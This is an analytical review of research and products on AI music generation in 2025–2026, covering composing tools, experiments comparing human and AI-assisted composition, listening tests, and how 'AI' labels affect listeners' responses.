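Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether the model was copying its training tunes. With chords added, 14.47% of its outputs overlapped heavily with a training tune, compared with 15.60% of real tunes, also with chords, that the researchers had held back from training. Irish tunes share a lot of material. This is some reassurance about copying, although a model can be as original as the tradition and still produce many familiar phrases.

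The study was limited mostly to single melodies in one tradition, and its requests came from templates. Fernandes and colleagues compared the trained model only with its original version, so the results don't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 need this training. No musicians tried the system, and the researchers say they haven't shown better music or successful co-creation. They also note that an ordinary program can move a tune to another key exactly, so that task alone doesn't require a language model.

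Others build the restraint into the software. *BeatEdit* (2026) generates symbolic music through explicit edits to a draft. In one of its methods, the model tags individual tokens for correction instead of rewriting the whole sequence. *MusiChat* (2026) combines a language model for conversation with separate models for symbolic music. It is designed to change the melody, rhythm or lyrics of one passage while preserving the rest. It is unclear which approach works best, because Fernandes and colleagues didn't test their model against either system.

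### Answering a pianist

*The Ghost in the Keys* (Bradshaw, Spangher and colleagues, 2025) describes Aria-Duet, a system that takes its direction from piano playing instead of typed requests. It uses a Disklavier, an acoustic piano that can record a performance and also play by itself. The pianist plays a passage and presses the left pedal to hand over to the model, Aria, which continues the music on the same piano until she presses the pedal again. During its turn, Aria decides the notes, their loudness and timing, and the use of the sustain pedal.

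Aria is an autoregressive model that predicts one note at a time. At first it needed one to two seconds after the handover to process everything the pianist had played. The researchers removed almost all of this delay by making the model process the performance in small chunks while she was still playing. Notes she was still holding at the handover caused another problem, because Aria needs the length of every note before it can predict the next. When the system cut those notes off, the model tended to continue in the same clipped style. The system now estimates how long they would have lasted, which adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of delay. The Disklavier's normal playback also adds a fixed half-second delay, so the researchers wrote a replacement that adjusts the timing of each note to its loudness.

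Pianists who tried an early version had two main complaints. The model imitated the sustain pedal by striking notes again, which sounded jarring on a real piano. It also tended to finish famous themes as their composers had written them, which frustrated classically trained pianists because they liked to start from well-known pieces. The researchers dealt with both problems by training the model further on recordings that included pedal movements and had fewer duplicate pieces.

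Bradshaw and colleagues think musicians have been slow to adopt composing models because of typed prompts rather than a dislike of giving up control. Aria-Duet doesn't test this. The pianists enjoyed using it, but there was no formal user study, and the musical analysis covers only a three-minute demonstration video. In that video, Aria kept to the style of two recent pieces absent from its training data, but the researchers found it less inventive with them than with familiar music.

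Live performance also gives musicians no chance to discard a system's poor response before the audience hears it, whereas a composer can generate ten continuations and keep one. Browne describes how Somax 2, another live system, limits the risk of a poor response by recombining fragments of a chosen collection of music. This keeps its output in style but restricts it to that material.

### Songwriting line by line

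HearMe, a songwriting app from Gil Weinberg's laboratory at Georgia Tech, leaves most of the writing to the user. Weinberg's motto is that music should be "played, not prompted." According to Georgia Tech's *Finding the Right Note* (2026), users play instruments, sing and write their own lyrics. The app offers suggestions one line at a time, including rhymes, synonyms, antonyms and ideas for structuring the song. It can also change a single word or line in the finished recording while keeping the voice and accompaniment the same. Weinberg, a lifelong musician who had never written lyrics, used it to make an album.

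So far, the public evidence about HearMe comes from the people who made it. The main difference between HearMe and Suno is that HearMe is meant for users who bring their own material, while Suno can also write a complete song for someone who has none. Precise lyric editing doesn't set HearMe apart from commercial generators, since Suno now advertises it too.

### Commercial generators in late 2026

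Suno released its current models on 9 September 2026. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes three versions: v6, for users who know what they want; v6-wild, which is less predictable; and v6-mini, which is faster and open to free accounts. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, told Engadget that musicians often want "a brainstorming partner" more than the single best output (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models*). Temperature controls the same trade-off between predictability and variety, although Suno's announcement doesn't explain how v6-wild achieves its variety.

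Users of v6 can use plain language to change one section of a song, such as giving the chorus to a gospel choir, or to replace a single lyric. They can also start from audio, images or video. Shulman, Suno's chief executive, promises that the rest of the song stays intact after an edit, but the announcement includes no measure of how often this happens. A measure like Fernandes and colleagues' count of unchanged bars would help, although an audio version would have to compare sounds instead of notes.

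Suno also sells Studio, a digital audio workstation, which is a program for recording, arranging and mixing music. In August, Phipps's *Introducing Studio 2.0* (2026) announced that users could record and edit MIDI notes on the timeline and use a MIDI clip as a prompt for new audio. The songwriter could play her melody on a keyboard and have the model generate the sound. Studio can also split a recording into stems, which users can export to other programs. In October, Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026) reported better detection of the first beat of the bar, which reduces the need to line clips up by hand. But Studio doesn't work with VST or Audio Units plugins, the add-on instruments and effects that many producers already own, according to Suno's help page. Suno therefore sells tools at both ends of the scale from assistance to replacement, but a list of features doesn't show which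 tools people mostly use.

Google's latest music model is Lyria 3.5, which Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3.5* still listed as its most advanced in November 2026. It arrived on 29 July in Google Flow Music, the company's song-making service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*. Google's guide for programmers rules out refining a clip through several prompts. But Flow Music users can keep revising the melody, lyrics or style without regenerating the whole song, according to Google's announcement as relayed in Li's *谷歌AI音乐再升级* (2026). The editing ability may therefore come from the software around the model.

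Udio's *Sessions* describes an editor in which paying users can extend and edit their own tracks, save different takes and undo changes. Fernandes and colleagues found in September 2026 that Udio, like Suno, let users replace a chosen stretch of a song. Udio settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music Group in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio*, 2025). It agreed to launch a new service in 2026, using a model trained on licensed music. In September 2026, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs* still described the service as in development.

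Universal has since signed a similar agreement with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company. ElevenLabs (2026) is developing a platform where fans can remix and combine songs by artists who choose to take part. Fans would start from a finished recording, which determines far more of the music than a text prompt does, but the original artist would have made nearly all of those decisions.

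## Experiments that compare composing with and without AI

Jose Oros, Rahul Telang and Richard Randall of Carnegie Mellon University ran probably the most direct test so far of whether a music generator improves what a composer writes. They asked 140 musically trained people to each create a 15-second melody on a small piano keyboard. A randomly chosen group could use Udio to generate tunes from text prompts for inspiration, while the others worked without AI. Other people then judged the melodies on creativity, enjoyment and musicality. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds*, the AI-assisted melodies were slower, used fewer notes and seemed less creative to the judges.

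The researchers assigned Udio at random, so the two groups should have differed in little else. In a survey, musicians who choose to use AI may differ from those who avoid it in skill, style or free time. The participants created the final melodies themselves, so this was assistance in a fairly strict sense, but it still seems to have made their work less creative.

Oros presented the results as a conference poster, and the university's announcement gives their direction but not their size. It also leaves out how the melodies compared on enjoyment and musicality. If 70 people worked in each condition, the gap in average creativity ratings would have to be at least about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings from melody to melody) to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The true difference would have to be nearly half a standard deviation for the experiment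 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But experiments of this size tend to exaggerate the small effects they detect, because underestimates rarely reach significance.

The slower speed may explain the smaller number of notes. Fifteen seconds contain 30 beats at 120 beats a minute but only 22.5 at 90, so a melody with the same rhythm would have a quarter fewer notes. If judges also hear busier tunes as more inventive, which is possible, part of the creativity gap would come from tempo, which a composer can easily change.

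The experiment doesn't show why access to Udio had this effect. Participants with access may have spent less time at the keyboard because they were writing prompts and listening to results. Choosing among results also takes effort, and the novice producers in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) found it challenging. Hearing a finished tune may also make it harder to think of a different one. A third group that listened to existing songs would help test this last explanation by showing whether any outside music has the same effect. However, Bradshaw and colleagues cite studies outside composition in which both newly generated and existing material stimulated people's creativity, and generated material helped more.

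The experiment's design also made it hard for Udio to be useful. Udio produces full recordings with voices and instruments, but the judges rated only a melody. The participants could already write tunes, so the experiment doesn't show what Udio does for people who can't. A single 15-second task also leaves no time to learn which prompts work, or to put a draft aside and return to it. Telang suggests that musicians may benefit more from using these platforms for inspiration than for whole songs, which may be true, but the participants did use Udio for inspiration.

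### Turning a story into a prompt

A text prompt is an awkward way to direct music because the composer has to put a sound into words, so the Carnegie Mellon result might reflect the interface more than the model. In *Decomposing the Associative Chain*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked 194 people, most of them amateurs, to describe a musical idea as they would to an AI system. Of the 181 clear answers, 61 contained only a story, such as a journey in pursuit of a dream, and 13 contained only musical instructions.

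Wu and colleagues then designed steps for getting from the story to the instructions. The steps rely on five pairs of opposites, which they call schemas: high and low, strong and weak, fast and slow, soft and hard, tense and harmonious. A person who imagines a child chasing a butterfly might choose "butterfly" as a theme word and describe it as delicate and agile. One chart links delicate with weak and agile with fast. A second chart links these to musical features, so the final prompt asks for a fast rhythm that grows quieter.

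The researchers randomly assigned 188 people in China to use either these steps or a reference sheet of musical terms. Each person wrote prompts for two themes, such as fire or an autumn poem. On seven-point scales, those who followed the steps rated their method 0.30 points higher for effectiveness (about 0.5 standard deviations) and 0.29 points higher for the control it gave them (about 0.4). They took longer and rated their method slightly lower for ease of use, though the difference in ease of use could be due to chance.

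Participants in this experiment heard no music, because Wu and colleagues left out the generator so that its speed and quality wouldn't affect the ratings. The gain in "control" therefore reflects how participants felt about writing a prompt, and it could disappear once they use a generator that doesn't follow much of what they wrote.

In a second experiment, which did include music, sixty new participants heard eight AI-generated excerpts based on prompts from the first experiment. Half of them also saw the chain of reasoning behind each excerpt, and this half rated the music as closer to its theme and easier to understand. The benefit for understanding was larger when the link between theme and music was unusual, such as a slow, low melody for plum blossom. But the explanations described the features the prompts had requested, so the higher ratings may partly reflect what listeners had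 just read.

A shared chart could also reduce collective diversity by leading many people to the same choices, but the evidence is mixed. For the fire theme, most people using the schemas chose "high" and "strong", and many asked for a crescendo. For a picture-based theme about a trip, schema users produced more varied descriptions than the other group, whose members tended to repeat obvious words such as "warm" and "train".

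### Letting musicians overrule the model

*Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model interprets a user's prompt for music. The 180 participants were music practitioners, split equally among those with up to one year of composing experience, one to ten years, and more than ten. Each used three interfaces in varying order, for two weeks each, with a week off in between. All three interfaces ran on GPT-4o. The first took prompts and returned music. The second also displayed the model's reasoning, and the third, Mutelier, let users edit that reasoning. Mutelier also warned users when the music was drifting back to common defaults such as C major.

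One beginner asked for a gentle but slightly unstable piano phrase, and the plain interface kept giving her slow broken chords in C major. Mutelier showed her the model's plan to resolve a suspension, that is, to let a clashing note settle into the chord. She deleted that step, and the next version kept the clash. A songwriter wanted seven beats to a bar, but the second interface changed his rhythm to four and he couldn't stop it. In Mutelier he replaced the step and kept his seven beats.

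The edits didn't always work. An experienced musician wanted a phrase in the style of Cantonese opera, with sliding notes and open fifths, which are two-note chords without the middle note that makes a chord major or minor. The plain interface fixed the slides to single pitches and filled in the chords. Mutelier let him delete the instruction to fill them in, but the next version only partly followed his request.

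Participants rated Mutelier highest and the plain interface lowest on all three measures: their ability to dispute the model's interpretation, their control over the process and the protection of unusual ideas. Hu and colleagues show the average ratings only on a chart. One questionnaire item also favoured Mutelier by asking whether users could challenge specific steps of the system's reasoning, which only Mutelier allowed. Measuring whether the music kept more unusual keys and rhythms would have been a stronger test of whether Mutelier protected unusual ideas than asking users. The most experienced group gave relatively lower ratings, which Hu and colleagues attribute to existing tools favouring expert intuition, but experts may simply have had less use for the feature.

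### What pupils do with a text box

Beginners have the most trouble knowing what to ask for. In the first of two studies in *MusicScaffold*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed 60 pupils aged 12 to 14 who used Suno and Udio in music lessons for 30 minutes a week over four weeks. Their teacher rated every prompt from 1, for a bare emotion such as "happy", to 5, for precise musical instructions tied to a feeling, and gave 86.6% of prompts a 1 or 2. When pupils disliked a result, they generated again without changing anything in 81.3% of their adjustments. Only 1.3% of adjustments involved refining the prompt or changing a setting such as tempo.

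Generating again may be a reasonable strategy, since each attempt gives a different song and a person can recognise a good one without being able to describe it. But 83% of these pupils said they wanted richer music and didn't know what else to change.

The second study compared three interfaces among 270 pupils in nine classes. Some classes typed prompts, some used sliders for features such as tempo and style, and some used MusicScaffold, a program that turns a vague request into musical features and explains each one. For example, it might suggest C major for an exciting song, explaining that the key sounds bright and simple. Pupils could change a feature, hear a short sketch and answer a question about whether it still suited their idea before generating the full song.

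| Measure | Typed prompts | Sliders | MusicScaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the two least specific levels | 88.9% | 78.9% | 31.1% |
| Musical elements per prompt, average score | 1.47 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Adjustments that only generated again | 76.7% | 42.2% | 28.9% |
| Adjustments that refined the prompt | 2.2% | 1.1% | 51.1% |
| Confidence in expressing feelings through music (1 to 5) | 2.01 | 2.37 | 3.60 |

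The sliders reduced plain regeneration, but mostly because pupils switched templates instead. Several said they didn't know what the options meant. This suggests the explanations helped more than the extra controls did, although MusicScaffold differed from the sliders in several other ways.

These results are less certain than the statistics suggest, because Hu and colleagues randomised nine classes but analysed the 270 pupils as independent cases. Pupils in one class share lessons and copy one another's ideas. If differences between classes accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, 270 pupils in classes of 30 would provide about as much information as 69 independent pupils. The large gap in specificity would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but the finding that MusicScaffold pupils wrote less repetitive prompts by the fourth week might not, because it only just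 reached significance.

It is also unclear how much the pupils learned, because the program supplied much of the vocabulary they used. One pupil, L, typed "happy song" in the first week and later asked for a melancholic jazz ballad in a minor key with a swing rhythm. A final test without the software would have shown whether the other pupils could do the same. The study had no group composing without AI, and no outside listeners rated the songs.

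### More control, but not clearly better music

These studies all found that the interface changes how people direct a model or how much control they feel, but none had independent judges compare finished pieces. The trial of *Amuse*, which suggests chords from images, text or audio, gives one reason not to assume that feeling more in control leads to better music. Songwriters felt more agency and creativity with it than with a plainer AI assistant, but they took about the same time with either, roughly 17.5 minutes, and rated the coherence of their music identically. They rated the music's potential to become a full song slightly higher with Amuse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

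Williams (2026), in *MultiVerse Keeps Creative Intent Alive*, reports a similar gain in control with a tool that adapts lyrics to each listener. The songwriter marks which words may change, such as the destination of a train, and the software rejects any version that breaks her rhyme scheme. Ten songwriters who tried it felt they had more control than with hands-off generators. These results don't show that Oros's participants would have written more creative melodies with a better interface, since they might only have enjoyed the process more.

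### Why AI seems to help writers

Researchers have more often compared finished work made with and without AI in writing than in music, so writing experiments offer the nearest comparison. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) retested in a Venice laboratory Doshi and Hauser's 2024 finding that AI can make an individual writer's work more creative. They asked 360 people, mostly economics students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make things by thought alone. They randomly assigned 212 participants to have access to ChatGPT and 148 to have none. Four outside raters, who did not know about the AI, scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

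Texts written with access to ChatGPT scored about 6.1 on average, compared with 5.7 for those written without it, a gap of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The Carnegie Mellon result was the opposite. A music experiment with 70 people in each group would detect a gap of this size less than half the time, so small studies of composers could easily miss a real benefit.

Access to ChatGPT alone didn't seem to help. The 49 people who had it but never used it scored about the same as those without it, and the gain came from the 163 who used it. Atzori and colleagues also found that scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. Participants decided whether and how much to use the chatbot, so these patterns may not reflect its effect. People who sent fifteen queries, for example, may have been struggling from the start. The average was about three queries, so the estimated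 peak at eight is also based on relatively few heavy users.

Judging from the conversation logs, ChatGPT seems to have helped people express ideas more than it helped them have better ones. People who asked it for ideas ended up with texts closer to its wording, and closer texts scored higher. Once Atzori and colleagues accounted for this overlap, asking for ideas had no clear effect of its own. In a similar experiment by Zhu and Zou, texts scored lower when more of their key words had come from the AI first. When Atzori and colleagues added that measure to their own analysis, the benefit of AI ideas remained, so the disagreement is unresolved.

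If the Venice explanation is right, it could account for why the results for writing and music differ. A writer can paste a good sentence from ChatGPT straight into her text, but a Carnegie Mellon participant who liked a tune from Udio had to pick it out by ear and play it on a small keyboard, losing the voice, the instruments and the production. She could use the model's idea but little of its execution, which seems to be what helped the writers.

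Skill may matter as well. Without AI, the Venice participants' scores were related to their results on a test of divergent thinking, in which people list words as different in meaning as possible. With AI, this relationship disappeared, suggesting that ChatGPT made up for some differences in ability. If so, trained musicians would gain less from a model than students with no special training in writing. The same tool might help a novice songwriter and distract an expert, but this can't be tested with the Carnegie Mellon sample.

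The comparison also depends on what AI replaces. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, reports a Penn State experiment in which 68 pairs of people and 72 people who each worked with AI did brainstorming and creative writing tasks. Those working with AI produced more, but the human pairs were more creative and had more diverse ideas, and their advantage grew as they worked. Many songs have several writers, and for a songwriter choosing between a colleague and Suno, this comparison is more useful than one between using AI and working alone.

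### Would music lose diversity too?

Doshi and Hauser also found that AI made stories more alike, but no study has directly tested whether this happens in music composition. Atzori and colleagues scored each text separately, and the Carnegie Mellon announcement reports how creative the melodies seemed but not how similar they were.

Music may narrow in the same way, since composers who use the same generator also share a source. Their prompts can be similar too. In the first MusicScaffold study, the teacher judged that more than 70% of the pupils' prompts were close to their classmates' or varied very little. But a music generator can produce different tunes from the same prompt, and a composer who has to rework the result at a keyboard will change it further. If a medium makes copying difficult, AI might help individuals less but also reduce the group's diversity less.

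Measuring the narrowing is also harder for melodies than for stories. The tunes C–D–E–F and G–A–B–C differ at every note, but the steps between their notes are the same, so most listeners would hear the same tune starting on a different note. A program would count them as completely different if it compared pitches and identical if it compared steps. Oros's team could run both comparisons on the 140 melodies it already has.

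### No long trial of professionals

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professional composers to work with or without AI for several weeks. The closest is Hu and colleagues' comparison of Mutelier with two other interfaces, which included 60 people with more than ten years' experience and let each of them bring their own project. But all three interfaces used AI, so the results can't show whether these musicians would have done better without it.

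Weeks of use could change the Carnegie Mellon result in either direction. A professional might learn which prompts are useful and discard most of the model's output, avoiding whatever made the short melodies duller. She might also come to rely on the model's usual patterns without noticing. Over two weeks, one songwriter in Hu and colleagues' study heard an unusual synthesiser sound grow more ordinary with each version, and described the process as being "tamed bit by bit".

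Such a trial would need about 330 composers, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Venice. Fewer would be enough if each composer worked both with and without AI, since differences in talent would then cancel out. But ideas and habits from one condition could carry over into the other, so Atzori and colleagues kept their groups separate. Hu and colleagues instead left one-week breaks between conditions, which may be long enough to forget a tune but probably not a new way of working.

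## Listening tests of machine-made and human-made music

A model can replace a composer only if people accept the music it makes on its own. In listening tests, general-purpose language models from 2023 and 2024 wrote much weaker melodies than music students, but listeners often failed to tell Suno's finished songs from human ones. Telling people that a machine made the music can also change how they respond to it, even when a person made it.

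### Continuing the same tune

The most tightly controlled comparisons come from Hanover University of Music, Drama and Media, where researchers gave people and models the same opening to continue. *The Creative Performance of the AI Agents ChatGPT and Google Magenta*, by Schreiber, Sander and colleagues, used a melody in the style of film music. Music students wrote 57 continuations, and ChatGPT 3.5 and Magenta Studio, an older composing program from Google, together produced another 111. Seventy listeners, most of them with musical training, rated the students' melodies higher on all four scales. In a 2023 University of York study, musically experienced listeners also rated excerpts from several composing systems below human-made ones.

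In *The Creative Musical Achievement of AI Systems Compared to Music Students*, Meier, Sander and colleagues (2025) repeated the Hanover experiment with three language models that were current in June 2024: Qwen 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. This time the opening was the chorus of a German pop ballad. Each model received it as a list of pitches and note lengths and wrote 25 continuations in the same format, while music students wrote 23 continuations in total. Software played all 98 with the same clarinet sound, so differences in performance or recording couldn't affect the ratings.

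Fifty-four listeners from music universities each heard 20 continuations, five by students and five by each model. They rated how convincing, logical and interesting each one was, and how much they liked it. The students' continuations again scored highest on all four scales.

| Scale | Gap in favour of students, 2024 study (dz) | Gap in favour of students, 2025 replication (dz) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 2.11 | 2.29 |
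| Logical and meaningful | 1.93 | 2.51 |
| Interesting | 1.74 | 1.11 |
| Liking | 2.23 | 1.79 |

The measure dz shows how consistently listeners preferred one kind of music. For each listener, the researchers subtract the average rating of the machine melodies from the average rating of the human ones. Then:

dz = (average gap) ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps)

Suppose three listeners rate the human melodies 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points above the machine ones. The average gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so dz, the average divided by the standard deviation, is 2. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a dz of 1.11 means that about 87% of listeners gave the human melodies a higher average rating, and a dz of 2.51 means that more than 99% did.

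These figures can't be compared with the much smaller 0.3 standard deviations by which ChatGPT improved people's texts in the Venice experiment. The Venice effect is measured relative to how much scores vary from text to text, while dz is measured relative to how much listeners differ in their preference. Averaging several melodies per listener also raises dz by cancelling out some of the random variation.

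The models made some basic mistakes. The ballad was in E minor, which has an F sharp, but the models often wrote a plain F. Many of their melodies also stopped abruptly without settling on a final note. A program like Liu and Tang's rule checker could have rejected many of these melodies before anyone heard them. The average rating also covered every continuation the models wrote. A songwriter would probably ask for ten and keep the best, so a low average doesn't show that the models were useless as assistants.

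Meier and colleagues conclude that musical creativity had improved little since the earlier study, and that more training doesn't guarantee better music. The comparison is weak evidence for these conclusions because the tune, the listeners and the models all changed between the two experiments. The newest models tested are also more than two years old, so the results can't show how well models from late 2026 would do.

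### Telling the melodies apart

After rating each continuation, the listeners in the replication guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. They correctly identified 546 of the 810 machine melodies they heard, a hit rate of 67%. They also mistook 62 of the 270 human melodies for machine ones, a false-alarm rate of 23%. The measure d′, which also appeared in the experiments on substituted chords, combines the two rates:

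d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 67% becomes 0.45 and 23% becomes −0.74. For all the answers together, d′ is 0.45 − (−0.74) = 1.19. Meier and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener separately and found an average of 1.09.

A listener with no bias towards either answer makes both kinds of mistake equally often, so z of the hit rate is half of d′. For a d′ of 1.09 this is 0.545, which corresponds to about 71% correct. The listeners gave 754 correct answers out of 1,080, or 70%. Three quarters of the melodies were machine-made, so someone who answered "machine" every time would have scored higher, at 75%. That person's d′ would be 0, so d′ is the better measure here.

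Machine-written notes aren't always this easy to recognise. In the 1990s, the composer David Cope played audiences real Mozart alongside imitations by his own software, and Schreiber and colleagues report that listeners usually guessed correctly only 40 to 60% of the time. Cope's program specialised in copying a composer's style from that composer's scores, while the Hanover models were given a tune and had to generate an ending for it.

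### Finished recordings

Music from text-to-music generators is much harder to recognise as machine-made. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 with songs by independent artists from a collection compiled in 2019, before Suno existed. Each listener heard four pairs. Two were random pairings, often of songs from different genres, and two were pairs that a program had rated as very similar in sound. Because every listener heard both types of pair in random order (a randomised crossover trial), differences in skill between listeners couldn't explain a difference in results between the two types.

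For each pair, listeners could pick one song as AI-generated, say that both or neither were, or say that they couldn't tell. The researchers analysed answers from the 308 people who passed an attention check and recognised none of the songs. When these listeners picked one song, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time for similar pairs. They picked one song in only 57% of their answers, and they were right in 34% of all answers.

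A d′ of 1.09 corresponds to 78% correct when a listener compares two pieces side by side, which is easier than judging one piece alone. Even the 66% for similar pairs is well below that. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the listeners in *Echoes of Humanity* didn't have to choose.

Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that pairing similar songs makes the AI one easier to spot. This is plausible, because a listener comparing a metal song with a pop song has many differences to consider that have nothing to do with AI. But the random pairs used only five AI songs, and the similar pairs used ten different ones. If those ten happened to be easier to recognise, the result would look the same. When the researchers allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the effect of similarity became less certain. If similarity made no difference, chance would still produce an effect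 at least that large about one time in ten.

Vocals seem to have helped listeners. Among similar pairs with lyrics, listeners were right 75% of the time, and their comments mentioned vocals more than anything else. People who had played an instrument for over ten years or already knew about AI music services also did better. Suno has released several new models since these songs appeared, so listeners may do worse on its current output.

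Listeners don't necessarily like AI recordings less. Figueiredo and colleagues cite a benchmark by Grötschla and colleagues in which people generally preferred AI songs to similar ones by independent artists. Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, found a more mixed result with film clips. They randomly assigned 88 people to watch the same 14 short videos with one of three soundtracks. One came from a database of human-composed film music. Stable Audio, a text-to-music generator, produced the other two, one from detailed prompts about the video's content and style and the other from simpler prompts that gave only emotional ratings.

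| Viewers' average rating | Human film music | AI, detailed prompts | AI, simple prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of the emotion (1 to 9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| Emotional arousal (1 to 9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Familiarity of the music (1 to 5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Fit with the video (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |

The AI music was more arousing and less familiar, but viewers found the emotion equally pleasant in all three groups. Music from detailed prompts fitted the videos best, but the human music was written for other films, and the researchers used ChatGPT to pick the closest emotional match. A composer working from the video itself might have done better. Fišer and colleagues also seem to have treated the 14 ratings from each viewer as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

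### Does human-sounding music appeal more?

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, studied which AI tracks sound human. They generated 76 instrumental tracks, half with Suno and half with Stable Audio, in 15 styles from swing to dubstep. They told one group of 57 listeners that the tracks were a mix of human and AI music, although all were AI-generated. The listeners rated each track from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). Suno's tracks averaged 3.64, slightly above the midpoint of 3.5, and Stable Audio's averaged 2.88.

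Listeners tended to prefer the tracks that sounded more human to them. The correlation was 0.78, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so perceived humanness accounts for about 61% of the variation in how much people liked different tracks. But the study can't show whether people liked a track because they thought a person made it, or thought a person made it because they liked it. A clear recording and a good tune could also raise both ratings, and Suno's tracks scored higher than Stable Audio's on both. The study included no human-made music, so it can't show how AI tracks compare with human-made ones.

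### Why melodies and recordings give different answers

The results for melodies and for finished audio differ partly because the studies used different models. The Hanover researchers used language models trained mainly on text, while Suno specialises in music. Meier and colleagues left Suno out because it could not accept their melody in a suitable format. Suno's Studio can now take a MIDI clip as a prompt, so a version of the experiment is probably possible with it.

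The tests also make different demands on listeners. A wrong note is easy to hear in an unaccompanied clarinet line, and everyone in the Hanover experiments heard the same opening 20 times, which made the continuations easy to compare. In a full recording, a convincing voice or drum part may distract from a dull melody. In the replication, 83% of listeners had taken at least ten years of music lessons, while half of those in *Echoes of Humanity* had little or no experience of playing an instrument.

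Selection probably matters too. The Hanover team rated all the output of the 2024 models, but people who post a Suno song on Reddit have usually chosen it from several attempts, which is a small human contribution. The human songs came from independent artists, so the test doesn't show whether Suno can match the best professional recordings.

### What a label does to the music

The label effect is the change in a listener's response when told that AI made the music, whether or not it did. Researchers can measure it by giving the same recording different labels. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, did this with 152 people and four one-minute instrumentals. Two were calm and two were upbeat, and each pair had one piece from Suno and one by a human composer. The researchers randomly gave listeners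 true labels, swapped labels or no labels.

| Labels | Preferred the AI track, calm pair | Preferred the AI track, upbeat pair |
|---|---|---|
| True | 41% | 37% |
| None | 69% | 39% |
| Swapped | 72% | 50% |

The calm Suno track was much more popular when listeners thought a person had composed it. Without labels, most people mistook the AI track in the calm pair for the human one, and 32 of the 34 people who preferred the AI track and guessed its origin thought it was human-made. Even listeners who strongly opposed AI in music chose AI tracks about two thirds of the time.

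The researchers also asked which track better conveyed the intended emotion. The labels made no significant difference to the answers, 59% of which favoured the human track and 34% the AI track. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri argue that preference alone is therefore a poor measure of music meant to calm or energise people. However, each mood had only one human and one AI track, so the result may reflect those four pieces more than a general difference between human and AI music.

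Myndstream, a wellness music company, employed Ray Chaudhuri and supplied the human tracks. According to MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*, it also gave money to the research group and wrote the briefs for both the composer and Suno. Lecamwasam collected and analysed the data independently. The announcement also states that listeners were often more moved by a track they believed was human, but the paper gives limited support for this. Listeners rated the human upbeat track as more energising than Suno's when they had true labels or none, and this difference disappeared when the researchers swapped the labels.

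Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, tested whether a label saying who or what composed a piece affects how much listeners imagine. People often picture a story, such as a chase or a journey, while listening to instrumental music. In the first study, 99 Americans heard six classical pieces, all by human composers, and guessed whether a person or a computer had written each one. They were more likely to imagine a story when they thought the composer was human. But imagining a vivid story could also have led them to guess that a person wrote the piece.

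To settle this, the second study assigned the labels at random. Three hundred people heard four human pieces and four imitations by AIVA, a composing program, each labelled "Human" or "AI". They imagined a story for 57% of the clips labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. Stories for clips labelled AI were also less engaging, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The true composer made no significant difference. The label effect in this study was real but small. Two earlier experiments with longer descriptions of the composer had results in the same direction, but most of these could have been due to chance, and Wu and Holmes consider the experiments too small to be conclusive.

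Stammer and colleagues found a less certain effect. They told one group that the 76 AI tracks came from film soundtracks and another that AI had made them. Average liking was 3.18 out of 5 with the soundtrack label and 2.88 with the AI label. A third group, which expected a mixture, gave 2.87, so suspecting AI may lower ratings as much as being sure of it, or the soundtrack label may have raised them. When the researchers accounted for differences between listeners, including attitudes to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 points and could have been due to chance. They conclude that these attitudes largely explain the effect. But they had assigned the groups at random and found no significant differences between them, so attitudes should have been similar across groups. A simpler reading is that the label effect was modest and the study too small to measure it precisely. Listeners with a more positive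 attitude to AI did like the music more, whatever its label.

### Would people pay less?

In 2024, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement tested whether knowing that a song is AI-generated changes how much people would pay to hear it and whether they want to hear it again. They used human-made and AI-generated pop and electronic dance songs, and told only some listeners which were which. On average, listeners preferred the AI songs. Learning that a song was AI-generated reduced both their wish to hear it again and the amount they would pay, mainly among pop listeners.

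Their summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether the label cancels out the AI songs' advantage. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes the full study as a working paper. In another of the team's experiments, which used only electronic dance music, the label didn't lower ratings.

Genre may explain some of this. Stammer and colleagues cite experiments by Shank and others in which an AI label reduced liking for classical music but not for electronic music, perhaps because people already expect electronic music to sound artificial. Their own study found no such difference, but with only about 60 listeners per group it could easily have missed one. If the pattern holds, accurate labels would protect pop and classical musicians more than producers of dance music, but only when listeners see the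 labels.

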